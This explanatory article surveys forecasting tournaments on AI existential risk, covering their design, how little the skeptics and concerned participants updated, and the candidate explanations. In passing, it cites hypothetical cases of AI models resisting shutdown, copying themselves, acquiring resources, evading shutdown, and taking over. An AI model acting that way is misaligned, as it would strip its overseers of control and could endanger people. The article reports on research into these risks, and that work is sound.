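# Why experts and forecasters barely update after structured exchange on AI risk

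## What structured exchanges on AI risk are and what updating means

In a structured exchange, people give forecasts, see and discuss each other's reasons, and may then revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to score them, ran the two best-documented exchanges on artificial intelligence. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity, and a smaller collaboration in 2023 dealt with AI alone. The organizers recruited people with widely different estimates and paid them to argue for weeks or months, but both times the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the tournament's 169 forecasters produced thousands of forecasts and millions of words, and describes the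 lack of convergence as the tournament's most puzzling scientific question.

Clancy (2023) describes the tournament's stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams of either generalist forecasters or subject experts, compared reasons and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged each forecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise once more. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The 2023 collaboration was more intimate, with 22 people spending eight weeks reading, writing to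 one another and talking on video calls.

### The two kinds of participant

Superforecasters are generalists with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments. They have shown skill at assigning probabilities to events, mostly on questions about geopolitics and economics that resolved within about two years. Forecasting human extinction by 2100 involves a technical subject, a distant date and an event without precedent. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, noted that there is little evidence on whether the skill carries over to any of these.

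Domain experts are participants whom the organizers recruited for their knowledge of a subject. According to Clancy, they typically worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Experts can claim to know how the technology works and what its builders are attempting, but they need not have a forecasting record. The term also covers many fields. Only about 30 of the 169 people in the tournament answered the AI questions as experts on AI, so the "expert" median on AI risk comes from a fairly small group.

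Nor does knowing AI amount to knowing the arguments about its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The tournament's experts were probably better read than that, since the organizers looked for people who had studied existential risk. That choice had a cost, though. About 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of Effective Altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good possible, in which worry about AI is common. (The figures come from a reader's quotation of the full report, under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.)

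Neither superforecasters nor experts have a track record so far that would oblige the other group to defer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers had become known. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field scored nearly the same. Experts did better on AI progress, having given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened across four benchmarks, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But accuracy on the short-run questions did not correlate with people's views on long-run risk.

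The 2023 collaboration grouped people by opinion instead. Its skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and its concerned group had 11 domain experts. The labels "skeptics" and "superforecasters" therefore overlap but are not quite interchangeable.

### What the forecasts are about

The two projects used three different outcomes, and a probability for one says little about a probability for another.

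| Outcome | Project | What AI would have to cause | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2022 tournament | The death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| AI extinction | 2022 tournament | Human extinction, or a world population below 5,000 | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Existential catastrophe | 2023 collaboration | Human extinction, or an unrecoverable collapse | 2100 |

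The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defines "unrecoverable collapse" as either world output below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or a human population below one million. Either condition must begin before 2100 and last without interruption for at least a million years. The output threshold is roughly a hundredth of world output in 2022.

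Estimates differ considerably depending on the outcome. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and AI extinction at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put them at 12% and 3%. People quoting these results also often confuse extinction from AI with extinction from any cause. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, at one point gave 6% and 1% as the two groups' estimates of extinction from AI, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause.

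All three definitions leave out some futures that many people would call disastrous. If AI systems took over every important decision while billions of people lived on in a working economy, none of the three definitions would be met. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which would plausibly cover that case. One reader of the 2023 results made this objection and estimated that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Someone who shares that view could look like a skeptic when asked about extinction and still be very worried about AI.

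### Probability as degree of belief

Nobody can count how often civilizations that build advanced AI die out, so a forecast of 3% cannot report a frequency. It expresses a degree of belief, which one can picture as a price: a person who is 3% confident in an event should regard three cents as fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. (A ticket on human extinction would never pay out, which is why the organizers had to find another way to reward the long-range forecasts.)

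Some analysts think a single probability is the wrong way to express a view on AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes asking instead how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Two forecasters may both answer 5%, one after weighing a lot of evidence and the other with almost none. The same new fact might shift the second far more than the first, but an observer couldn't tell that from their answers. The objection seems right, but the exchanges collected single probabilities, so any updating has to be measured as changes in those.

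An update is a change in someone's stated probability after new information or argument. The standard account of how large it should be is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

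The left side gives the new odds, after the evidence, which equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The old odds, the first term on the right, come from the prior, the probability a person assigns to the claim before taking in the evidence. The likelihood ratio, the last term, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. She then reads that a model resisted attempts to switch it off during a test, and judges that such a report is twice as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Her odds of catastrophe rise from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of about 18%. If she had judged the report equally probable in both worlds, her estimate would have stayed at 10%, however vivid the report. It would have fallen if she had judged the report less probable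 in a world headed for catastrophe.

If two people who start at the medians of the 2023 groups receive the same report, with the same likelihood ratio of 2, the skeptic should move from 0.1% to 0.2% and the concerned participant from 25% to 40%. Both update correctly and in the same direction, but the gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40. The gap does not change in log odds, a scale on which equal evidence moves everyone by the same amount. The skeptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 333 to reach 25%.

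Participants seldom state likelihood ratios, but readers can often calculate them. The 2023 collaboration asked about a possible finding by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Karger said in the interview that the skeptics would go from 0.1% to about 1% if METR found this. That would multiply their odds by about ten, so they regarded such a finding as strong evidence. They also gave it only about a 1% chance.

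People can therefore disagree because they start from different priors or because they assign different likelihood ratios to the same facts. Bayes' rule is harder to apply to arguments, because it describes an ideal reasoner who already sees every consequence of what she knows, and a new argument may contain no new facts. Real people do learn from arguments, but the rule offers little help in deciding how much they should. A changed estimate also doesn't prove that the exchange changed it. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023, three attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

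### Why an exchange should move people

The simplest reason to update after an exchange is that each side has information the other lacks. An AI researcher may know that a supposed technical obstacle has already been overcome. A superforecaster may know how rarely predictions of sudden upheaval have come true. Suppose two people both start at 10%. One learns something four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and rises to 31%. The other learns something unrelated that is half as probable if the claim is true, and falls to 5%. When they share what they know, each multiplies the original odds by four and then by one half, and both arrive at 18%.

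They could have got there without sharing any facts. If the first person knows that the second started at 10%, reasons well and is now at 5%, she can infer that he has seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of about one half, so his opinion is itself evidence for her. This also holds, though less exactly, outside the idealized case. If a careful person who has thought about a question for years disagrees with you, that is some reason to suspect that you have missed something. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* argues that each party to a disagreement should consider their own fallibility and adjust for the fact that others think differently. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a much stronger result, that under certain conditions, including identical priors, rational people cannot knowingly disagree.

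Ordinary experience also suggests that discussion has some effect on beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents on subjects other than AI. About 34% described some shift in belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to class as either. These are self-reports, and a modest shift is easy to report. On AI, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) documents an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Among attendees who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The 89 respondents chose to attend a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they are not representative of the public, but the pattern fits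 the idea that people with the least information have the most to learn.

### The candidate explanations

Against that expectation, organizers, participants and outside readers have offered a range of explanations for why the exchanges moved so few people.

- The two sides start from different assumptions about the world: skeptics tend to presume that it changes slowly, while concerned participants think of what happened to large mammals on most continents once humans arrived.
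- Almost no decisive evidence arrives soon, a difficulty that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had described before the tournament began as slow feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes.
- Participants had too little time, or spent it in a poor format, as some from 2022 suggested when they recalled comment threads among mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for a reply.
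- The rewards for changing one's mind were weak, since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay for it.
- The case for AI risk runs through several theoretical steps, and a person may understand each of them without trusting the chain.
- Opinions on AI risk mark membership of a community, and people may weigh evidence so as to stay in good standing with those whose judgment they value.
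- People look for confirmation of what they already think, an account that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, tied to the fading prospect of embarrassment when a forecast lies far in the future.
- Those who stayed to the end were unusual, given that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out of the tournament.
- Holding firm was reasonable, because a forecaster who moves toward others merely because they hold an opinion takes independent information away from the group.

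## What moved and what did not in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June through October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar's write-up swaps these two numbers, but it also lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, more than the 80 that the swap would allow.) Among the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate. AI specialists therefore made up about a fifth of participants, which limited how many of them any one superforecaster could have argued with.

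### Who saw what, and what the organizers rewarded

Participants first forecast alone, which gave the organizers a baseline. They then forecast in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in merged teams, and finally after reading what other teams had written. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the expert teams mixed subjects, so an AI researcher's first discussion partners could easily have been a nuclear analyst and a climate scientist. Any revision at this stage came from talking to people of broadly the same background, because experts could try to persuade superforecasters directly only after the teams merged.

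Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, and each team also wrote a "rationale" summarizing its members' main arguments. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. The organizers also asked each person to answer a random subset from a pool of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of training AI systems or the state of democracy.

The organizers wanted both accuracy and persuasion. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked for explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction, and they gave prizes for good ones. Accuracy was harder to reward for distant dates, so they used reciprocal scoring for anything after 2030. Participants gave their own probabilities and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and those whose predictions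 came closest scored highest. The hope is that people who can predict what other careful people will conclude are also good at working out the truth. Hadshar reports some evidence that this holds for short-range questions, but it is unclear whether it holds for long-range ones.

Under this scheme, a superforecaster who correctly predicted the experts' median would be rewarded even if the experts had not persuaded the superforecaster. The scheme also offered prizes for persuading others, but no direct reward for changing one's own mind.

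### Where the forecasts ended up

These are the final medians on AI, with the number of people who answered.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

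The tournament's forecasts are now a historical record. Participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has since found that both experts and superforecasters, especially superforecasters, underestimated how fast AI would improve.

The groups disagreed more about the near future than about the century as a whole, at least in relative terms. The experts' median for AI extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about eight times for 2100. Superforecasters placed only about a twelfth of the century's extinction risk before 2050, while experts placed more than a third of it there. (These shares are rough, since each cell is a separate median.)

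Agreement on when powerful AI will arrive would have left most of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in place. The organizers tested something close to this in a survey after the tournament, which asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or that transformed the world to a comparable degree. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts for AI extinction. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still about six times as high.

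Even that much sensitivity to AGI may be an artifact of the survey's wording, which asked about human extinction without naming a cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same figures people gave in the survey when assuming that AGI arrives. The groups of respondents differ somewhat, so the match could be a coincidence. But if people answered the question as written, assuming that AGI arrives may have changed their estimates very little.

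### AI compared with the other risks

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. In relative terms, the two disagreements are nearly the same size.

| Extinction by 2100 from | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject | Gap in percentage points | Experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' |
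|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | Almost none | About 1 |

There were only about a dozen nuclear experts, so their median could easily have come out differently. Still, the pattern suggests that superforecasters were not unusually dismissive of AI risk. Their estimates of nuclear risk were lower than the specialists' by about the same factor, and the AI gap looks bigger because both groups thought AI was more likely to cause extinction. Karger also concluded from the last row that experts do not simply inflate their numbers for anything improbable, since they did not do so for asteroids. This may be because the geological record gives everyone the same base rate to start from.

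Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction.

The organizers left questions about pandemic catastrophe out of the main tournament because the project's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens in detail could spread dangerous ideas. Participants answered these questions only once, in the survey afterwards, so their answers can't be used to measure persuasion. Superforecasters gave 0.8% for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 and 1% for one from a natural pathogen. For extinction, they gave 0.01% and 0.0018%, respectively.

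### How much anyone moved

On the risk questions, Karger and colleagues concluded that "neither side materially moved the other's views". The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. "Materially" leaves room for small shifts, and the median can stay the same while forecasts on either side of it change considerably, so the spread matters too.

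The superforecasters' answers varied widely. Their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, but the highest answer in the first round was 21.9%. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average, was 2.6 percentage points, or about 26,000 times the median. A few high forecasts can produce a standard deviation that large. The lowest answer at every stage was zero, which may have been rounded. If someone meant it literally, Bayes' rule implies that no argument or discovery could have changed their forecast, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

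The difference between the groups seems unlikely to be noise, even though the answers were so scattered. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement calculated 95% confidence intervals around the median forecasts of extinction from all causes by 2100. The upper end of the interval was twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times the lower end for experts forecasting in their own field. Intervals that narrow cannot account for a sixfold gap between medians of 1% and 6%.

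Forecasts did move on one shorter-run question, the cost of the most expensive AI training run. Experts began far above the superforecasters and came down after discussion, while superforecasters rose by less, so most of the convergence came from the experts. One argument for low forecasts was that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. The final median forecasts for 2024 were $35 million among superforecasters and $65 million among experts. A reader of the full report judged that the experts' forecasts had been too low even before the discussion and looked worse after it. If so, the experts became less accurate by deferring to people who knew less about the subject.

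This example is limited evidence. Karger said the tournament had too little data to measure convergence on the short-run questions, because participants kept adding answers over time and relatively few forecast the same question both early and late. Part of any apparent movement could therefore come from a change in who was answering.

The organizers also asked participants, when they joined and again after the tournament, how they would divide resources among the risks. The resources were an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophe. Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Before the tournament, they had put AI first. The evidence is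 weak because not everyone answered the later survey, but this shift suggests that the experts did not persuade the superforecasters.

The same answers show considerable agreement about what to do. Superforecasters who put the probability of extinction from AI well below 1% still wanted the next dollar and the next researcher to go to AI risk. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI risk was underfunded at the time, even if they would give it less in total than nuclear risk.

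### What happened inside the teams

The written rationales mostly set out both sides' arguments without resolving the disagreement. A team would note that its "optimists" doubted AI would develop as quickly as its "pessimists" expected, then give each side's reasons. Karger, whose staff summarized the discussion, said it centered on how fast AI would progress, whether developers could make AI systems act on human values, and whether people would choose to deploy powerful but risky systems.

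Much of the argument about extinction concerned logistics. Several teams pointed out that an AI would have to find people in the most remote places on Earth, since the question required the population to fall below 5,000. One noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and another argued that an AI would have no particular reason to exterminate isolated tribes, just as it would have none to exterminate raccoons. Those who gave higher estimates replied that an AI could use many methods, including engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once.

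An expert could fully accept the point about remote tribes and concede little, because it bears on extinction and hardly at all on a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The final medians look consistent with that. Superforecasters thought AI catastrophe between five and six times as likely as AI extinction, and experts thought it four times as likely. Most of the gap between the groups was already present in their forecasts of catastrophe.

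Some of the successful persuasion was on background questions several steps removed from the final estimate. One superforecaster who expected AI to matter a great deal this century recalled a teammate who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. The superforecaster pointed the teammate to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the problem then looked solvable. But the teammate probably had other objections of the same kind, and the two never discussed them. The superforecaster thought the early discussion was moderately productive but became drastically less so after a couple of weeks.

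Others were unmoved by the exercise. One participant, who had put the probability of extinction from AI at 22% during the tournament, wrote afterwards that seeing the results had hardly affected that estimate, and that it had since gone up.

### Who gave the higher and lower numbers

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also gave higher ones, on average, for biological threats and nuclear weapons. This makes it harder to treat the dispute as one about AI in particular. If part of a person's forecast comes from a general sense of how fragile civilization is, a good argument about AI can change only the rest, and most of the arguments in the tournament were about AI. Karger took the correlation as a hint of a deeper difference in outlook, one of the hypotheses the 2023 collaboration set out to examine.

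The other pattern is that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar compares the top fifth of scorers in each group with the whole group. For AI catastrophe by 2100, the 16 best-scoring superforecasters had a median of 1.82%, against 2.13% for all superforecasters, and the five best-scoring AI experts had a median of 3%, against 12% for all AI experts. For AI extinction, the top scorers' medians were 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts.

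If predicting others well is a sign of good judgment, the low forecasts deserve more weight. But five people is a tiny group, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have known what their friends would say.

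People often guess what others think by starting from their own opinion, so some participants may also have scored well because their opinions happened to be near the medians they had to predict. That could explain why the best-scoring experts were closer to the superforecasters than other experts were. It doesn't explain the extinction figures, because both sets of top scorers gave estimates below either group's overall median.

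### Criticisms of the design

The most common complaint is about who counted as an expert. The organizers approached labs and universities but also advertised on blogs and Twitter, and they accepted some graduate students along with well-published AI researchers. In a survey, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk. People who choose such work are more likely than their colleagues to think the danger is real, so the experts' medians of 12% and 3% are probably higher than a random sample of AI researchers would have given.

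One reader who commented on the announcement argued that academics who agree to spend months debating extinction with strangers are probably more open to unorthodox ideas than most, and so may find arguments about extinction easier to accept. The reader suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group and giving everyone a personality test. The organizers had acknowledged in an appendix that their experts could not be called representative, but did not say how they were likely to differ.

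Several participants had doubts about the other group as well. One wrote that they had apparently been classed as a superforecaster without being one. Others recalled teammates who barely took part or who gave impossible answers, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050. These recollections are anonymous, and a few such answers usually have little effect on a median. Low effort matters more when measuring persuasion, because participants who never read the other side's reasons look the same in the data as those who read them and were unconvinced.

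Criticism of the sample applies mainly to the groups' starting estimates. An expert panel full of people worried about AI would explain a high starting median, but wouldn't by itself explain why the panel's estimates stayed put after months of contact with skeptics.

Question wording may have affected the estimates more than the organizers expected. In a separate survey of the public, they found that the median estimate of extinction risk was about 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds ("1 in so many"), after seeing example probabilities in the same form. That is a difference of roughly 750,000 times, far larger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity under the announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a weaker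 effect among the tournament's participants, since most experts arrived with settled opinions and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. The reader who had raised the point agreed, but replied that even a thousandfold shift would change the meaning of the results. When they published, the organizers had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, but they had begun a project on eliciting very small probabilities.

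The background material is a poor explanation for why experts and superforecasters stayed apart, since everyone had the same list of earlier estimates and one would expect it to draw the two groups together. For the AI questions, the list included seven estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One reader thought that the experts had stayed close to that figure while superforecasters were better at resisting its influence. A participant with a high estimate had the opposite worry, that people had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the extreme "doomer" position and were reluctant to go above it.

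Karger defended the wording by saying that the team had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered everything from annoyance to extinction. This work ensured that people were arguing about the same event, but different definitions still produced very different answers. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI", which the organizers defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060, yet in the survey afterwards they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070.

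The Unjournal (2024), which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the organizers' working paper. After the journal version appeared, The Unjournal used an AI model to compare the two versions. According to that comparison, some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but several major suggestions remained unaddressed, including a request for further statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or the model could be wrong. The request for more statistics seems fair here, because with about 30 AI experts whose answers differ by factors of thousands, it is hard to tell by eye whether a small shift in a median is real.

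The last criticism is that the tournament tried to cover too much. It had 59 questions on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate, and the organizers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. The superforecaster who had explained Pearl's work to a teammate would have preferred to skip most of the questions and argue about a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Karger partly agreed and called the lack of data on short-run convergence a flaw that came from asking about so many subjects at once. He wanted follow-up work to concentrate on a few questions about AI.

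## The 2023 collaboration between skeptical and concerned forecasters

The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts nearly agreed about the next few years of AI but not about extinction. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, while their forecasts of extinction differed eightfold. To find out why they disagreed about extinction, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2023 collaboration from 1 April to 31 May. Its central question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. An article on the work followed in the journal *Risk Analysis*, and Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reproduces the article's title page.

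The organizers also wanted to know whether the tournament had been a fair test of persuasion. Damien Laird, who wrote a post-mortem in March 2023, thought that team discussion had dwindled. The blogger Scott Alexander later suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part, recalled no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. Alexander and McCluskey wrote in July 2023, after the second study had ended, so their comments can't have shaped its design, but the design addresses both.

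The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under rules, often with a neutral umpire. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance what evidence would shift their views. Normally they then collect that evidence. One of the scholars in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* credited the joint studies with showing when each side's intuition held. The 2023 participants could agree on tests but had to wait for the results, because they could not run an experiment on the year 2100.

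### Who took part

The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the tournament. The organizers chose people who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, had explained their forecasts well and had seemed collaborative to staff or fellow participants.

For the concerned group, the organizers wanted people who would put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10% and could explain why. They started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk and also paid for this study. They then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and among generalists at research groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of the people they found had strong public records in short-run forecasting, so the study did not cleanly separate people who know AI from people who can forecast.

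The organizers' expectations were sometimes wrong. Three concerned participants started at 10% or less, one of them at 4%, while two skeptics started at 3% and 1.5%. The most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant therefore started only one percentage point apart.

Open Philanthropy funded the study and recommended participants, and its staff suggested reading for the skeptics and supplied a speaker. In principle, a panel of its researchers would also have decided whether AI had caused a catastrophe. More than 80% of the panel would have had to believe that the event would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. This involvement should not have biased the forecasts in an obvious direction, but it does mean that the concerned group mostly represents the thinking of one intellectual circle and people close to it.

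### Eight weeks of exchange

Before the discussions began, the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with experts from DeepMind, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group had no comparable program on, for example, the record of failed predictions about technology. The skeptics also put in more time, a median of 80 hours against 31 for the concerned group. If missing information had been the main obstacle, the skeptics would probably have moved more.

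Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. In one thread, a skeptic with the pseudonym Blake asked why a hostile and more or less immortal AI would bother to kill everyone within a human lifetime when it could do so slowly. The moderator answered that the universe is expanding, so the resources within any agent's reach shrink every year, and an agent trying to maximize something would have reason to hurry. The moderator added that humans might also build a rival to it. The moderator called this speculation but, in this thread at least, was supplying arguments for the concerned side.

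Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one member of the other group. The two tried to summarize each other's views and then to think of cruxes, questions whose answers could be expected to change someone's view on the larger dispute. Staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls and left a few unmoderated. At that pace, a participant would have spoken at length with about four of the 11 people on the other side.

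Participants and staff came up with roughly 250 ideas for cruxes. In each two-week round, the organizers turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, mostly about events before 2030. Participants spent around ten minutes on each question, giving the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The most promising ideas then went into a slower round, where participants spent about an hour on each question. In all, the group answered 33 quick questions and four slow ones. By the participants' own forecasts, no question would close more than about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

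### How far the forecasts moved

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

(The concerned group's final mean looks like a small slip, since the 11 individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list average 23.4%.)

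Rosenberg and colleagues call this mild convergence, but it depends on very few people. The same person had the concerned group's median forecast at the start and at the end, and lowered it from 25% to 20%. If that person had not changed their forecast, the group's median would have remained at 25%. The skeptics' median rose only because one of the three people at 0.1% moved to 0.12%.

The means aren't much more reliable. The skeptics' mean fell although their median rose, because the two skeptics with the highest forecasts lowered them, from 3% to 2% and from 1.5% to 1%. More than half of the fall in the concerned group's mean came from one person, who went from 60% to 30%.

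The direction of the changes is more informative. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, five left them unchanged and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one left theirs unchanged and one corrected a typo that had produced the tiny figure at the bottom of the opening range. So something led the concerned group to lower its forecasts, while the skeptics' changes look like small adjustments in both directions.

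### Why the concerned participants came down

Three of the six gave reasons related to the public and political response to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The participant who cut their forecast from 60% to 30% wrote that the shift in public consciousness had made a coordinated slowdown more likely, and mentioned a public statement on AI risk by most of the field's leading figures. The participant at the median wrote that the response had exceeded their already fairly high expectations. The third participant went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their original model of the risk had left out. These three account for about 70% of the fall in the group's mean.

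The third case is harder to classify. Skeptics had argued throughout that people would notice the danger and respond to it, and a concerned participant who starts to take regulation seriously may have absorbed some of that argument without crediting it. But the newspapers alone might have had the same effect.

Concerned participants seem to have underestimated how much policy news would move them. When the organizers asked how particular policies would affect their estimates, they mostly expected to change little, but several then changed their estimates a good deal because of policy attention that fell well short of enacted law. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as a limitation because much of the study consisted of asking people what would change their minds.

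Of the remaining three, one gave no reason for moving from 4% to 2.4%. Another had relied on a historical comparison with the fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, and went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that it was less bleak than they had thought.

Of the six, only the participant with the highest forecast credited the exchange itself. After discussions on the forum, this person went from 65% to 55% because they now put about 10% on futures in which AI takes over but people survive, perhaps because the AI keeps them to trade with distant aliens. This was a real update on the question as the organizers posed it, since those futures didn't count as existential catastrophes, but the person was no less worried that AI would take over.

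### Why the skeptics moved up and down

Among the skeptics, the largest increase in percentage points was from 0.4% to 1.1%. This participant had come to worry about a period when AI systems were gaining control over people but were not yet clearly superior. They compared it to the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens an established one. They also now thought it more likely that an AI would have no connection with human concerns. Both reasons are about the substance of AI risk, though the participant did not mention hearing them from the concerned group.

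Another skeptic doubled their forecast from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly after rereading the question. They had focused on the requirement that a collapse last a million years and overlooked that a disaster this century would count even if humanity didn't die out until 2120 or 2220. Warnings from people who had helped develop the technology, such as Geoffrey Hinton, also played a part. The skeptic had reached 0.3% before lowering the forecast, after concluding that the definition's economic threshold implied the death of at least 85% of humanity. One of the smaller increases, from 0.05% to 0.07%, was made simply because 77 years is a long time to forecast.

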